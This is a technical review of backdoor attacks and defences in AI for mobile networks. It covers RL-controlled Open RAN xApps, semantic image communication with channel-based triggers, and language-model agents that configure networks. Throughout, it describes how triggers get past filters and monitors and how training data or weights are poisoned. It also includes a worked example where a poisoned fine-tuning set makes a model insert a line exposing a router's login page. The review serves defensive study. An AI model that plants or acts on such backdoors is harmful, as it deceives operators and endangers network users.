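The method comes from *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which tested it on two Atari games. It relies on the fact that measurements tend to change together. When a user's signal weakens, for example, the bitrate usually falls and the error rate rises. Clean KPIs therefore vary mostly in a few directions, each a fixed combination of KPIs. The filter keeps the variation along those directions, which together are called the safe subspace,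 and removes the rest.

### Projection onto normal directions

The operator first runs the xApp where no attacker can add a trigger, such as a test cell, and records the KPIs. It computes their mean μ and ranks the directions by how much the recordings vary along them, using a standard method called singular value decomposition. The leading directions form the columns of a matrix *U*. For each new measurement *s*, the filter computes:

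$$\hat s=\mu+UU^{\top}(s-\mu),\qquad \rho=\lVert s-\hat s\rVert$$

The filter projects *s* onto the normal directions and passes the result, ŝ, to the xApp. The alarm score ρ is the size of the part that the filter removed. An alarm sounds when ρ exceeds the 99th percentile of scores for clean measurements, so about 1% of clean measurements also set it off.

Suppose there are only two KPIs, rescaled to have a mean of zero and the same spread, and they normally rise and fall together. The filter then replaces both values with their average. The table shows the filter's effect on a clean measurement and on three triggers added to the point (1, 1).

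| Case | Measurement | After the filter | Alarm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, with a little noise | (1.1, 0.9) | (1, 1) | 0.14 |
| Trigger (1, −1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| Trigger (−3, −3) | (−2, −2) | (−2, −2) | 0 |
| Trigger (2, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 1.41 |

The first trigger breaks the usual relation between the KPIs, and the filter removes it completely. The second resembles an ordinary drop in both KPIs, so it passes through the filter unchanged and raises no alarm. The filter removes only part of the third.

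### Four attacks on a two-action xApp

Uddin and colleagues tested the filter on part of the Open RAN dataset that Polese and colleagues recorded. The xApp received eight KPIs: the bitrate, error rate and modulation setting in each direction, the received signal power and the downlink signal-to-noise ratio. Each input covered 20 time steps, or 160 numbers. The filter kept 20 directions, estimated from 2,048 clean inputs. Applying it takes about 6,400 multiplications per decision, so the delay should be negligible.

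The xApp had two possible actions, one that maintained the quality of service and one that degraded it. Uddin and colleagues planted backdoors with versions of the TrojDRL, SleeperNets, BadRL and Q-Incept attacks.

*BadRL*, by Cui, Han and colleagues, poisons only the moments when a wrong action does the most damage. It calculates an attack value for each state, which is the expected return from the best action minus the expected return from the attacker's target action. If the best action is worth 10, a target action worth 2 gives an attack value of 8, while one worth 9 gives a value of 1, which makes the state hardly worth poisoning. The attack also adapts the trigger to each state. It achieved success rates of almost 100% by poisoning 0.003% of training steps, about an eighth of the share that TrojDRL needed.

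Q-Incept avoids the extreme rewards that can expose SleeperNets during training. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) reports that the older attacks produced rewards from −5 to +6 in the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1. Q-Incept keeps rewards within the normal range. It looks for steps that led to high returns, adds the trigger to the stored observation and replaces the recorded action with the target action. If a simulated car did well by driving forward, the altered record shows a trigger and a right turn followed by the same good result, so the agent learns to turn right when the trigger is present.

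Uddin and colleagues simplified both attacks. Their Q-Incept adds invented experiences to the training data instead of altering real ones, and their BadRL does not optimise a trigger for each state. They describe the same basic KPI change for all four attacks, which lowers bitrates, raises error rates and lowers the modulation setting. The tests therefore cover several ways of planting a backdoor but a narrower range of triggers.

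In the main tests, the filter restored essentially all of the lost return for all four attacks. For one attack, the average return was 0.170 without the trigger, −4.646 with it, and 0.167 with both trigger and filter, so the filter recovered 4.813 of the 4.816 lost, or 99.9%. The filter also prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful actions that the triggers would otherwise have caused. The alarm score separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUROC of 0.98 to 1.00. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

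### Why the filter could hardly fail

These results follow partly from the experiment's design. In both training and testing, Uddin and colleagues removed every part of the trigger that lay in the normal directions before adding it to the inputs. What remained lay entirely in the space that the filter discards, so a filtered input is the same with or without the trigger, whichever attack planted the backdoor. The tests show that an xApp can learn a backdoor from such a trigger and still choose the right action on filtered inputs, but not that a real attacker's trigger would lie in the discarded space.

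Choosing the right action was also easy, because it was always the same one. An xApp that ignored its measurements and always maintained service would have scored perfectly. The return adds little information, because it mostly reflects how often the xApp chose the harmful action, which carried a fixed penalty each time. Very little of the measured damage came from worse network performance. With a penalty of zero, the average return under attack was −0.16, and with a penalty of 0.12 it was −4.91. Over a 50-step episode with a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 0.12 at every step adds up to 4.74, almost exactly the difference.

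The smallest calibration set raises the same doubt. Uddin and colleagues report full recovery with eight clean examples, which they call states in one place and episodes in another. They are almost certainly states, meaning single 160-number inputs, because the largest set on the same scale has 2,048 examples, and 2,048 episodes of 50 steps would require 102,400 inputs from a dataset of 16,482. Once the mean has been subtracted, eight states can vary in at most seven directions, so they cannot define the 20 that the filter was supposed to keep. The xApp still did well with so little of its input, which suggests that it fell back on the safe action when information was missing. A controller that chooses among 21 resource allocations, like the one in the live attack, would probably need more of its measurements.

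Bharti and colleagues proved a limit on how much return an attacker can cost a filtered agent, provided the trigger lies outside the safe subspace. In the form that Uddin and colleagues use, the limit is:

$$V^{*}-V\;\le\;\frac{L}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\sum_{i>d}\lambda_i}\;+\;\varepsilon$$

*V*\* is the best achievable return, and *V* is the return of the filtered agent under attack. The λᵢ are the variances of clean data in the removed directions, and *L* measures how sharply the agent's decisions change with its input. γ is the discount factor, and ε is the error from estimating the directions with limited data. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1 / (1 − γ)² is 10,000. Even when the filter kept 80 directions, the removed variance was 0.69. Its square root is 0.83, so the first term is 8,300 × *L*. If rewards are at most 1 per step, no return can exceed 100, so the limit is informative only if *L*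 is below about 0.012. An agent that switches abruptly between actions has a much larger *L*.

The proof also requires an impractical amount of clean data. The amount grows with *D* / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²), where *D* is the number of inputs and ε is the error. For 160 inputs and an error of 1, this is 16 billion examples, ignoring constant factors. The case for the filter therefore depends on the experiments.

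### Triggers that resemble normal variation

Uddin and colleagues also ran the test without moving the trigger out of the normal directions. The table shows how much of each trigger lay outside those directions and how much of the lost return the filter and a second defence, an autoencoder, each recovered. They trained the autoencoder only on clean KPIs, and it passes its reconstruction of each input to the xApp.

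| Attack | Share of the trigger outside normal directions | Recovery with the filter | Recovery with the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The share is a ratio of lengths, so the parts inside and outside don't add up to 100%. A trigger with 67.4% of its length outside still has about 74% inside, by Pythagoras' theorem, and that part reaches the xApp. Uddin and colleagues conclude that the share alone predicts recovery. The order of the four results is consistent with this, but no trigger had a share between 67.4% and 98.5%, the range in which the filter apparently goes from mostly failing to working. They also report 7.5% recovery for SleeperNets in another comparison and don't explain the difference.

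The alarm also failed on the three attacks that the filter didn't stop, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. It often scored TrojDRL's triggered inputs as slightly more normal than clean ones. A small neural network that used ratios and other combinations of KPIs separated triggered from clean inputs with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four attacks. However, it was trained on examples of both, and an operator who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered examples.

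The autoencoder's results are more useful evidence because it needed only clean data. It can learn nonlinear relations between KPIs, whereas the filter is limited to linear ones. But the results come from the same two-action task, so the autoencoder too may have succeeded partly by turning unusual inputs into ordinary ones that led to the safe action.

An attacker who expects a linear filter would choose a trigger that overlaps normal variation. An attacker who can only influence the radio signal may have no other choice, because weakening the signal changes the bitrate and error rate together, as poor coverage does. The trigger in the live xApp attack might also pass the filter. If the filter keeps the direction in which power headroom varies, it accepts every value along that direction, including the trigger's value of 15, which lies between the two recorded values. Checking power headroom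 against a list of known values would catch this trigger more reliably.

The calibration recordings must also be free of triggers. When 10% of them contained the overlapping triggers, recovery from BadRL fell from 99.9% to zero, because the filter had learned to treat the trigger's direction as part of normal measurements.

Researchers disagree about how much projection harms an agent when there is no attack. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested the original method on Atari games and found that it cut the average clean score from 445 to 212 in Breakout and from 1,663 to 902 in Seaquest. Chen and colleagues measured a much smaller loss in Breakout, from 22.9 to 21.5, but they stopped each game after 550 steps, which left less time for small errors to accumulate. Neither group tested projection on a network controller.

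### Searching for harmful behaviour

Chen and colleagues' tree search, Plan2Cleanse, looks for inputs that make the xApp perform badly, whether or not those inputs look unusual. A trigger that overlaps normal variation is therefore no harder to recognise than any other, provided the search reaches it. To use it, the operator needs a realistic simulator instead of clean recordings.

In the simulated mobile network, one malicious phone supplied the trigger as a sequence of signal measurements. Chen and colleagues counted a sequence as a trigger only if it disrupted another user's previously stable connection. Each search looked up to ten steps ahead, so its 1,000 episodes might take around 10,000 simulated steps.

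The sequences the search found resembled the planted triggers without matching them. For the most responsive backdoors, the found sequences were an average distance of 0.77 from the planted trigger, compared with 1.14 for harmless sequences. Once the xApp is running, the defence intervenes only when a user's behaviour resembles a sequence the search has already found, so the operator has no protection against a trigger the search missed. The ORAN-DEFEND filter acts on every input, so it can remove a trigger that nobody has discovered.

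An operator could also monitor the xApp's decisions. BehaviorGuard, the method from Yu and colleagues, compares the probability that an agent assigns to each action with the mean and standard deviation from clean runs:

$$\text{drift}=\frac12\sum_k\left(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2$$

Suppose an agent normally gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the probabilities change to 0.7 and 0.3, each is four standard deviations from its mean, so the drift is (4² + 4²) / 2 = 16. After five high drift values in a row, the defence starts acting, and half of the time it replaces the agent's action with one recorded at the same point in clean runs. In Breakout, this raised the score under attack from 33 to 518.

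The method would need changes for Open RAN. A sealed xApp may output only its chosen action, without probabilities. Also, unlike an Atari game, network traffic doesn't restart from the same position, so the right action 30 seconds into a clean recording may be wrong 30 seconds into live operation.

### Checks on the running controller

Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, protect the system around the xApp by adding three checks to a working controller connected to an emulated radio network. Only one of these checks has much chance of stopping a backdoor that was in the xApp from the start.

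The first check searches incoming messages for the signatures of 100 known attacks. It detected all 100, as expected, because the researchers had injected the same signatures it searches for. A trigger made of valid KPI values has no such signature, so it would pass the check.

The second check could catch the trigger, though it can't find the backdoor. A neural network checks ten consecutive records from each user for changes that don't fit the usual pattern. In the tests, an attacker increased the average and spread of chosen users' KPIs by 20% to 50%. The network detected 98.0% to 99.4% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of the genuine ones. With 500 users each reporting once a second, that is one false alarm every 10 to 20 seconds. Alimohammadi and colleagues tested only this kind of manipulation and warn that slow, subtle changes might escape detection.

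This check also cannot catch changes made to KPIs after it runs. The detector stores approved KPIs in a shared database, where other xApps read them. One of the attackers that Lacava and colleagues describe changes KPIs in the controller's database, which would be after the check. Alimohammadi and colleagues assume that the controller's own platform is secure. A filter placed directly in front of the xApp, as in ORAN-DEFEND, would receive the altered values before the xApp does.

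Checking messages and KPIs delayed the data by less than 9 milliseconds with 50 users and less than 80 milliseconds with 500. These delays are acceptable for an xApp that acts once a second but too long for one that acts every 10 milliseconds. Alimohammadi and colleagues let such fast xApps bypass the KPI check, which leaves them without its protection.

The third check tests whether the running xApp has changed. Every five seconds, the controller sends it a random number. The xApp hashes this number together with the contents of its memory and returns the result. The controller does the same with a snapshot taken before installation and compares the two hashes. This check detected every attempt to inject code into a running xApp, but it misses a backdoor planted by the supplier, because the backdoor is already in the snapshot and the hashes match.

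The check is better suited to catching someone who changes the model after installation, if the hashed memory includes the model's parameters. Alimohammadi and colleagues tested it only against injected code, and acknowledge that an attacker who controls the xApp could keep an unaltered copy of the program to answer the controller's requests while malicious code runs elsewhere.

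## Semantic communication systems triggered by the wireless channel

In a conventional radio link, the transmitter compresses a message, adds redundancy to protect it from errors and converts the bits into a signal, all in separate steps. The receiver reverses each step, and the aim is to deliver every bit correctly, regardless of meaning. In semantic communication, a neural network encoder converts the message directly into a small set of I/Q values, and a neural network decoder rebuilds what the receiver needs to know. For example, a car sharing a camera image of a junction may only need to convey the traffic sign. Meng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications*, explain that conventional links use capacity to send data that is irrelevant to the meaning.

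Developers train the encoder and decoder together, with a simulated channel between them:

$$z=f_\theta(x),\qquad \hat z=Hz+n,\qquad \hat x=g_\phi(\hat z)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *z* is the transmitted signal and x̂ is the rebuilt image. *H* is the channel's gain, which changes the signal's strength and phase, and *n* is noise. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the difference between x̂ and *x*. The decoder therefore also learns how the channel distorts signals, so the channel can serve as a trigger.

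Semantic communication still lacks the standards needed for practical deployment, according to Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) in *Towards Native AI in 6G Standardization*. Most current designs serve a single task, and their quality is hard to compare across devices and uses. Companies including Huawei and Qualcomm presented related ideas in March 2025 at a workshop of 3GPP, the body that writes mobile network standards. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in 6G* (2026) expects many contributions based on small language models to go through a study phase at 3GPP before they can become binding specifications.

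Prototypes of semantic communication systems exist. The newspaper *Beijing Youth Daily* (北京青年报), in *6G北京市重点实验室两项重磅成果发布* (2026), reported a third-generation "semantic box" and test systems for satellite images and two-way video. The technology is expected to be used in 6G, which is still in trials. Tomás (2026), in *China launches 6G pilot program as field trials accelerate*, describes a government programme to prepare for a commercial rollout. All the attacks described below were simulated.

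### A mark on the image

An early attack put the trigger in the image. In *Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning-Driven Semantic Communications to Backdoor (Trojan) Attacks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2022), the encoder compressed a handwritten digit of 784 pixels into 75 transmitted values. A classifier at the receiver read the digit from the rebuilt image, and the digit counted as the meaning. The encoder and decoder learned to minimise:

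$$L=R+0.2\,\max(S-\tau,\,0)$$

*R* is the difference between the original and rebuilt images, *S* is the classifier's loss on the rebuilt image, and τ is its loss on the original. The second term penalises the two networks only when transmission makes the digit harder for the classifier to recognise. Training alternated between the two networks and the classifier.

The trigger was a white plus sign of nine pixels in a corner of the image. In the default setting, the attacker added it to images of 4s and relabelled them as 9s. The stated poisoning rate was 25%, which apparently means a quarter of the 4s, or about 2.5% of all images, since 4s make up about a tenth of the dataset. Across all pairs of digits, the attack success rate averaged 90.4% and ranged from 79.9% to 99.2%. The plus sign had no such effect on a system trained without poisoned images, so the backdoor caused the errors.

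The attack worked better with less noise or more transmitted values, because the decoder then reproduced the plus sign more accurately and the classifier could respond to it. Sagduyu and colleagues suggest that a system under threat should transmit with less power and fewer values, as long as it can still read clean images. This would reduce accuracy somewhat, and the protection is limited because an attacker who knew of the policy could choose a larger mark that survives the compression.

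### Noise or fading as the trigger

The 2022 attack required the attacker to alter the image before transmission or add an equivalent change to the signal. *A Channel-Triggered Backdoor Attack on Wireless Semantic Image Reconstruction* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by using a property of the channel as the trigger. One version uses the power of the noise, and the other uses fading, the variation in a signal's strength and phase when it arrives by several paths. When the trigger is present, the decoder produces a false image whatever the sender transmitted.

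The attacker is a dishonest supplier who controls all the training. In each batch, a share *P* of the images passes through a simulated channel with the trigger, and the attacker sets the false image as their target output. The rest pass through a normal channel, with the original images as targets. Training minimises the usual weighted sum of the two losses, with weight *P* for the false image and 1 − *P* for the true ones.

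The original images stay unaltered, so the decoder can learn to tell triggered transmissions from clean ones only from the received signal. A noise trigger makes this easy. If the signal has a power of 1, the total received power is about 1.03 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 dB and 32.6 at −15 dB. The decoder can therefore recognise the trigger from the size of the received values alone. The two parts of the loss also hardly conflict, because at −15 dB too little of the true image gets through for even a decoder without a backdoor to rebuild it.

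Wan and colleagues measured image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the error in the pixels with the full range of brightness. At 20 dB the typical error is 10% of that range, and at 40 dB it is 1%. The table shows results for systems that sent one value for every six in the image, with the channel at 15 dB in normal operation and at −15 dB for the trigger.

| Images | True image, honest system | True image, backdoored system | False image, with trigger | Attack success rate |
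|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 54.8 dB | 54.1 dB | 61.4 dB | 100% |
| Small colour photos (CIFAR-10) | 42.0 dB | 44.3 dB | 51.4 dB | 100% |
| Larger photos (ImageNet) | 31.2 dB | 30.2 dB | 32.8 dB | 99.8% |

An attack succeeded if a classifier assigned the rebuilt image to the false image's class. The false images were sharper than the true ones because the decoder had to memorise only one picture. Without the trigger, a classifier's accuracy on the backdoored system's images was within one percentage point of its accuracy on the clean system's. On the small photos, with a trigger at −10 dB, poisoning 1% of each batch gave a success rate of at least 99.9%.

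The fading trigger also succeeded more than 99% of the time on the small photos but did more damage to ordinary images. Their PSNR fell from 43.3 dB to between 37.4 and 39.9 dB, depending on the type of fading. This drop barely affected a classifier's results, but a buyer who compared the PSNR with that of a system without a backdoor would notice it.

The fading result may depend on how quickly the channel changes. The simulation's formula gives each transmitted value its own random gain, so the signal for one small photo contains 512 separate samples of the fading. In a slower channel, a single gain might apply to the whole image, and the decoder would have much less information to help it recognise the pattern.

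### Who controls the trigger?

An attacker can produce noise with a jammer, but lowering the link's signal-to-noise ratio from 15 dB to −15 dB requires a thousandfold increase in noise, and the jamming signal must reach the receiver with about 32 times the power of the legitimate one. Jamming this strong would also block a system without the backdoor. The backdoor adds deception, because the user receives a clear but false picture instead of an obviously ruined one.

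An attacker can use a weaker jammer when the trigger is closer to normal conditions. In one of the other systems that Wan and colleagues tested, normal training covered signal-to-noise ratios from 0 to 20 dB and the trigger was at −2 dB, where the noise has 1.6 times the signal's power. The attack still succeeded every time. But a passing lorry or a neighbouring transmitter could also push a link from 0 to −2 dB, so this backdoor might well activate by accident. The researchers also found that a noise trigger works over a range of levels around the chosen one, which makes accidental activation more likely.

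Wan and colleagues present activation without the attacker's involvement as an advantage. In their example, a drone flies from open country into a dense city, where buildings scatter the signal, and the change in fading activates the backdoor. The attacker would not need to be there, but could not control when the backdoor activated or whom it affected. Any customer who tried the system in a city would repeatedly see the same false picture. A channel condition common enough to occur without the attacker's help is also likely to occur during testing. If the condition is rare, the attacker has to wait for it or use a jammer. Wan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that users with similar channels could activate a trigger meant for someone else.

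One experiment tested whether noise could activate the wrong backdoor. The system apparently used fading as its trigger. Without fading, the false image's class appeared less than 10% of the time at every noise level. This rules out accidental activation by noise alone, but not by ordinary fading of the type the attacker chose.

Because the noise trigger has only one dimension, a defender can search for it. In a test that Wan and colleagues call noise titration, the defender feeds the decoder pure noise of increasing strength. A clean decoder produces shapeless output, while a backdoored one suddenly produces a clear picture. A classifier automates the check by counting the outputs it recognises with more than 80% confidence. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the false image. A fading trigger would presumably require a similar search over types of fading. The test doesn't remove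 the backdoor, and Wan and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the system to pass it.

### A weak signal on a shared channel

A transmitted waveform gives the attacker more control than the state of the channel does. Sagduyu and colleagues (2026) simulated two senders that transmit small colour photos at the same time, so their signals add at the receiver. Separate decoders rebuild each sender's image and identify its subject. The attacker wants the receiver to assign every image from sender 2 to one class but process sender 1's images as usual.

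The trigger is a fixed random pattern of 100 complex values, the same length as the transmission of one image. During training, the attacker adds this pattern to the received signal in a random share of the updates and replaces sender 2's correct label with the target label. In those updates, sender 1's decoder still learns from clean signals and correct labels. The images stay correct for both senders, so anyone looking at sender 2's reconstructed image would still see the right object.

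Unlike most of the triggers for modulation classifiers, this one passes through its own simulated channel, with random strength and phase. The pattern can remain recognizable because the channel rotates all of its values by the same angle. The trigger can also be weak. At −10 dB relative to the legitimate signal, it has a tenth of that signal's power, though still ten times the noise power in these tests. In principle, a receiver can find a known pattern beneath stronger signals by multiplying the received values by the pattern and summing the products, because the pattern's contributions accumulate while the rest largely cancel out.

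The attack success rate against sender 2 stayed high over a broad range of trigger powers and poisoning rates, and fell when either was small. Averaged over all settings, the attack lowered the accuracy of the two senders' labels by 0.07% and PSNR by 0.12 dB. Timing mattered more, and success dropped almost to chance when the pattern arrived with a different delay from the one used in training. Training with random delays largely solved this. With the trigger at −10 dB and a poisoning rate of 10%, choosing delays from a window of five values kept 94.6% of the original success rate, and a window of ten kept 91.5%. The attacker must therefore still time the signal to within about a tenth of an image's transmission.

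The evidence that the trigger has little effect on sender 1 is incomplete. Sagduyu and colleagues infer this from the receiver assigning sender 1's images to the target class about 10% of the time. With ten equally common classes, a receiver would produce that figure whether it classified every image correctly or guessed at random.Sender 1's accuracy while the trigger is being transmitted would settle the question, though the trigger is weak enough that severe damage seems unlikely.

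Transmitting a waveform doesn't change the training labels, so the attacker also needs some access to the training, as with the amplifier trigger for modulation classifiers.

### Correct labels on triggered signals

Sagduyu and colleagues defend the receiver by adding a trigger to the signal during training while keeping the correct labels for both senders. Training alternates between clean, poisoned and defensive updates. The defence reduced the attack success rate to roughly chance at every trigger power and poisoning rate. Average accuracy was 0.32% higher and PSNR 1 dB higher than in the system without an attack, perhaps because training with disturbed signals made the decoders more robust in general.

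How much the defender must know about the trigger is unclear. Sagduyu and colleagues state that the defence doesn't need the exact trigger and learns from independently generated ones. Yet their formulas for the defensive signal and the attack contain the same fixed waveform, and they describe adding it in the same way. If the waveforms were identical, the result is unsurprising, because the correct labels contradict the false ones. The result is much stronger and harder to explain if the waveforms were different, because two random patterns of 100 values have little in common, and a decoder could learn to ignore one and still respond to the other.

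It is safer to assume that the defence requires knowledge of the trigger. Even on a more generous reading, the defender must know that the trigger is an added waveform and roughly how long and strong it is. Tusar and Sazid's results for intrusion detectors suggest caution, since their defence also looked far better when the server had the exact trigger.

### One trigger, four false images

Each attack so far has one target behaviour. *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor with four. A neural network generates a faint pattern for each image, and the attacker adds it at a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of its full strength. Each strength leads to a different false image. For instance, if the full-strength pattern brightens a pixel by 0.04, adding 0.01 selects the first false image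 and adding 0.03 selects the third.

The attacker controls the training and can later alter images before transmission. The training loss rewards producing the four false images, transmitting clean images faithfully and keeping the triggers hard to see. It also pushes the encoder to represent clean and triggered images differently.

Yang and colleagues tested five communication systems on four image datasets. At 25 dB, with a stated poisoning rate of 20%, the attack's average success rate exceeded 99.9% in every case. Clean images lost 0.5 to 2.2 dB of PSNR. At 5 dB, the attack succeeded 94% to 98% of the time. With 5% poisoning, the success rate fell to about 50% at 25 dB and 30% at 5 dB.

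The share of altered training data is higher than these poisoning rates suggest. The attacker makes four triggered copies of each selected image, so selecting 20% of 40,000 images adds 32,000 triggered examples to the 40,000 clean ones, or 44% of the total. Even at the 5% rate, where the attack is weak, triggered examples make up about 17%. A supplier who controls the training could add this many, but someone who only contributes data probably could not.

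Yang and colleagues also measure success in a questionable way. They compare the output with the false images by structural similarity, a score that is highest for identical pictures, and count an attack as successful if the score exceeds a threshold three standard deviations below the average for clean outputs. As written, nearly every clean output would pass, yet they report a success rate of zero for clean systems. They probably meant three standard deviations above the average. That threshold would sensibly test whether the output resembles a false image more than chance would explain, but not how faithfully the output reproduces that image.

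Their defence, semantic smoothing, adds random noise to every image before encoding and averages the resulting outputs. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and masks the faint trigger. It reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all tests, and clean images lost less than 0.5 dB. The main assumption is that the defender can process images before they enter the encoder.

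The transmission overhead depends on how many noisy copies the sender transmits. A single copy with this much noise has a PSNR of 12 dB. If the system passed the noise on unchanged, the receiver would have to average about 250 copies to reach the 36 dB reported for handwritten digits, which would defeat the system's purpose of saving capacity. A compressing encoder removes some noise, so the actual number of copies may be much lower.

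Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a trigger can change the averaged output:

$$\max_i\big|S(x)_i-S(x')_i\big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\;\lVert x-x'\rVert_2$$

*S* is the averaged output, *x* and *x′* are the clean and triggered images, and σ is the noise's standard deviation. With σ = 0.25, the factor is 3.2. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the limit is informative only if the trigger's total length is below 0.31. For a small colour photo with 3,072 values, that is an average change of about 0.6% of the brightness range per value. For stronger triggers, the evidence for smoothing comes from the experiments, which did not test an attacker who trains the trigger to withstand noise.

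### Detection by semantic similarity

If the developer controls the training and only the data is suspect, removing poisoned images before training avoids the problem. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks via Similarity in Semantic Communication Systems* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that trains first on trusted data and later on images from users. The encoder from the first stage converts each new image into a list of numbers. The defender measures the Mahalanobis distance between this list and the average list for the trusted images, and rejects the image if the distance is too large. This distance accounts for how much clean images normally vary in each direction. If clean values have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, and the two vary independently, a shift of 1 counts as 0.5 in the first and 2 in the second.

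The test used handwritten digits. The attacker put a watermark on images of a 4 and relabelled them as 1. The result depended on the threshold:

| Threshold | Poisoned images detected | Accuracy over all images |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the average distance of clean images | 100% | 96.5–97.0% |
| 98th percentile of clean distances | 100% | 99.1% |
| Largest clean distance | about 79% | 97.7–99.1% |

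The largest clean distance is a poor threshold because a single unusual but genuine digit can set it. Wei and colleagues recommend the 98th percentile of the clean distances, at which the defender discards a few clean images and catches all the poisoned ones.

The poisoning rates that Wei and colleagues state, from 5% to 50%, can't all be shares of the tested data. If 30% of the data were poisoned, missing a fifth of the poisoned images would by itself reduce accuracy to about 94%, but they report at least 97.7%. They altered only images of the digit 4, so the true share probably stayed near a tenth of the tested data.

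The method's main assumptions are a large trusted dataset, here 10,000 images, and an encoder free of tampering. It also works only if the trigger noticeably shifts the encoder's output. Wei and colleagues tested one watermark, and the faint patterns from the multi-target attack might shift the output less. The method would miss the channel-triggered attack because that attack's training images carry no mark.

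## Language models used to run and configure networks

A large language model learns to predict text, and can then answer questions, write configuration files and call other programs. Much of a network operator's daily work involves text, such as alarms, logs, fault reports and manuals. A language model that calls other programs to complete a task is known as an agent. A backdoor could make an agent change the network without an engineer acting on its output.

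### What operators use them for

Fault diagnosis is a common use of language models in networks. Bose and Adyapak (2026), of the equipment maker Ericsson, write in *A Survey of Security, Privacy, and Ethics of Large Language Models* that agents increasingly help operators sort faults, summarise logs and query operations systems.

Other tools write configurations. The agents presented in *INTA* (2025) translate network configurations, and did better than existing methods on industry datasets. In intent-based networking, an engineer states a goal, such as giving a hospital's traffic priority, and the system works out the settings. Cisco advertises its version with the words "You set intent and the system executes." *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) lists the usual stages: translating the goal, verifying the result, resolving conflicts, deploying the settings and monitoring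 the network afterwards.

*Autonomous networks are one thing* (Pearce, 2026) describes agents that analyse data, find faults and recommend actions, and calls acting without human intervention a longer-term ambition. Deutsche Telekom already lets agents act on their own in one area, through RAN Guardian, a system built on Google's Gemini models that went live in Germany in November 2025. According to Geelen in the company's announcement, one agent searches public directories and social media for upcoming events, another checks whether nearby antennas can cope, and a third reallocates resources or adjusts configurations. In *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, Geelen reports that the system triggered over 100 corrective actions autonomously in its first month. During the 2026 Carnival season, it checked 611 mobile sites and adjusted only five.

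Other operators describe a gradual handover. Verizon is moving towards agents that act while the company keeps control of goals and limits, according to *Where the agentic world kicks in* (Blackman, 2026). An Orange executive quoted in RCR Wireless News' *The Agentic Network* (2026) expects agents to move from assisting people to recommending actions, then to acting within set boundaries. Cisco's agents can present a plan for approval before they execute it, according to Techzine's *A deep-dive into Cisco’s AgenticOps approach to network operations*.

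A diagnosis or a draft configuration can't change a live network until a person or another program applies it. An agent with permission to execute can change the network without approval, and so can a drafting tool whose output goes straight to deployment.

### Routes into a language model

Yang and colleagues sort backdoor attacks on language models by the kind of text that carries the trigger. In the first kind, the attacker publishes a poisoned training dataset containing the trigger, and developers download it. Triggers include unusual characters, pairs of words that work only when both appear, and a style of writing.

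The trigger can also be the fixed wording that a developer puts around each user's input. In one clean-label attack, the attacker uses a particular question only with training examples of one class, so the model learns to answer with that class whenever it receives the question.

Developers often fine-tune a model on instructions written by many contributors, and an attacker among them can similarly plant a backdoor by poisoning some of the instructions. Yang and colleagues describe an attack that succeeded by altering several dozen instructions, without changing the inputs or labels. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such a backdoor can carry over to more than ten tasks that were not in the poisoned data and survive further fine-tuning. It also describes a backdoor that responds to a topic instead of a particular phrase.

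The last kind of attack in the overview manipulates the worked examples that a user includes in a prompt. One such attack makes the model answer incorrectly by replacing characters in those examples with similar-looking ones. This doesn't change the model or its training, so by the usual definition it is an evasion attack rather than a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues treat altering a model's weights (its parameters) as a technique that attackers can combine with several of these triggers. In *BadEngram*, for example, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed 0.019% of the parameters of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model that anyone can download. The altered model complied with 47.8% of harmful requests on one benchmark and 64.0% on another when the trigger was present, compared with 0.9% and zero without it. All the changes were in a memory component separate from the main network, so a check of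 the main network's weights would have missed them.

Yang and colleagues' overview mentions communication networks in its title, but the experiments it covers used general text tasks, such as classifying film reviews.

### From a poisoned example to a harmful setting

In a hypothetical example, an operator fine-tunes a language model on 20,000 pairs of requests and router configurations. An attacker working for a contractor has altered 250 of the pairs, a poisoning rate of 1.25%. Each altered request mentions a site called Northgate, and each altered configuration is correct except for one extra line, which lets any internet address reach the router's login page.

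Fine-tuning teaches the model to predict the configuration from the request. The name Northgate is the only part of a request that predicts the extra line, so the model learns to connect the two. The operator then tests the model on 1,000 old requests for other sites and finds nothing wrong.

Months later, an engineer asks the model for a configuration for a new router at Northgate. The model's draft contains 200 correct lines and the harmful one. If the engineer must approve the draft, the attack succeeds only if they overlook that line. If an agent applies the draft itself, the login page is exposed within minutes, although the attacker still needs a password or another weakness to get in.

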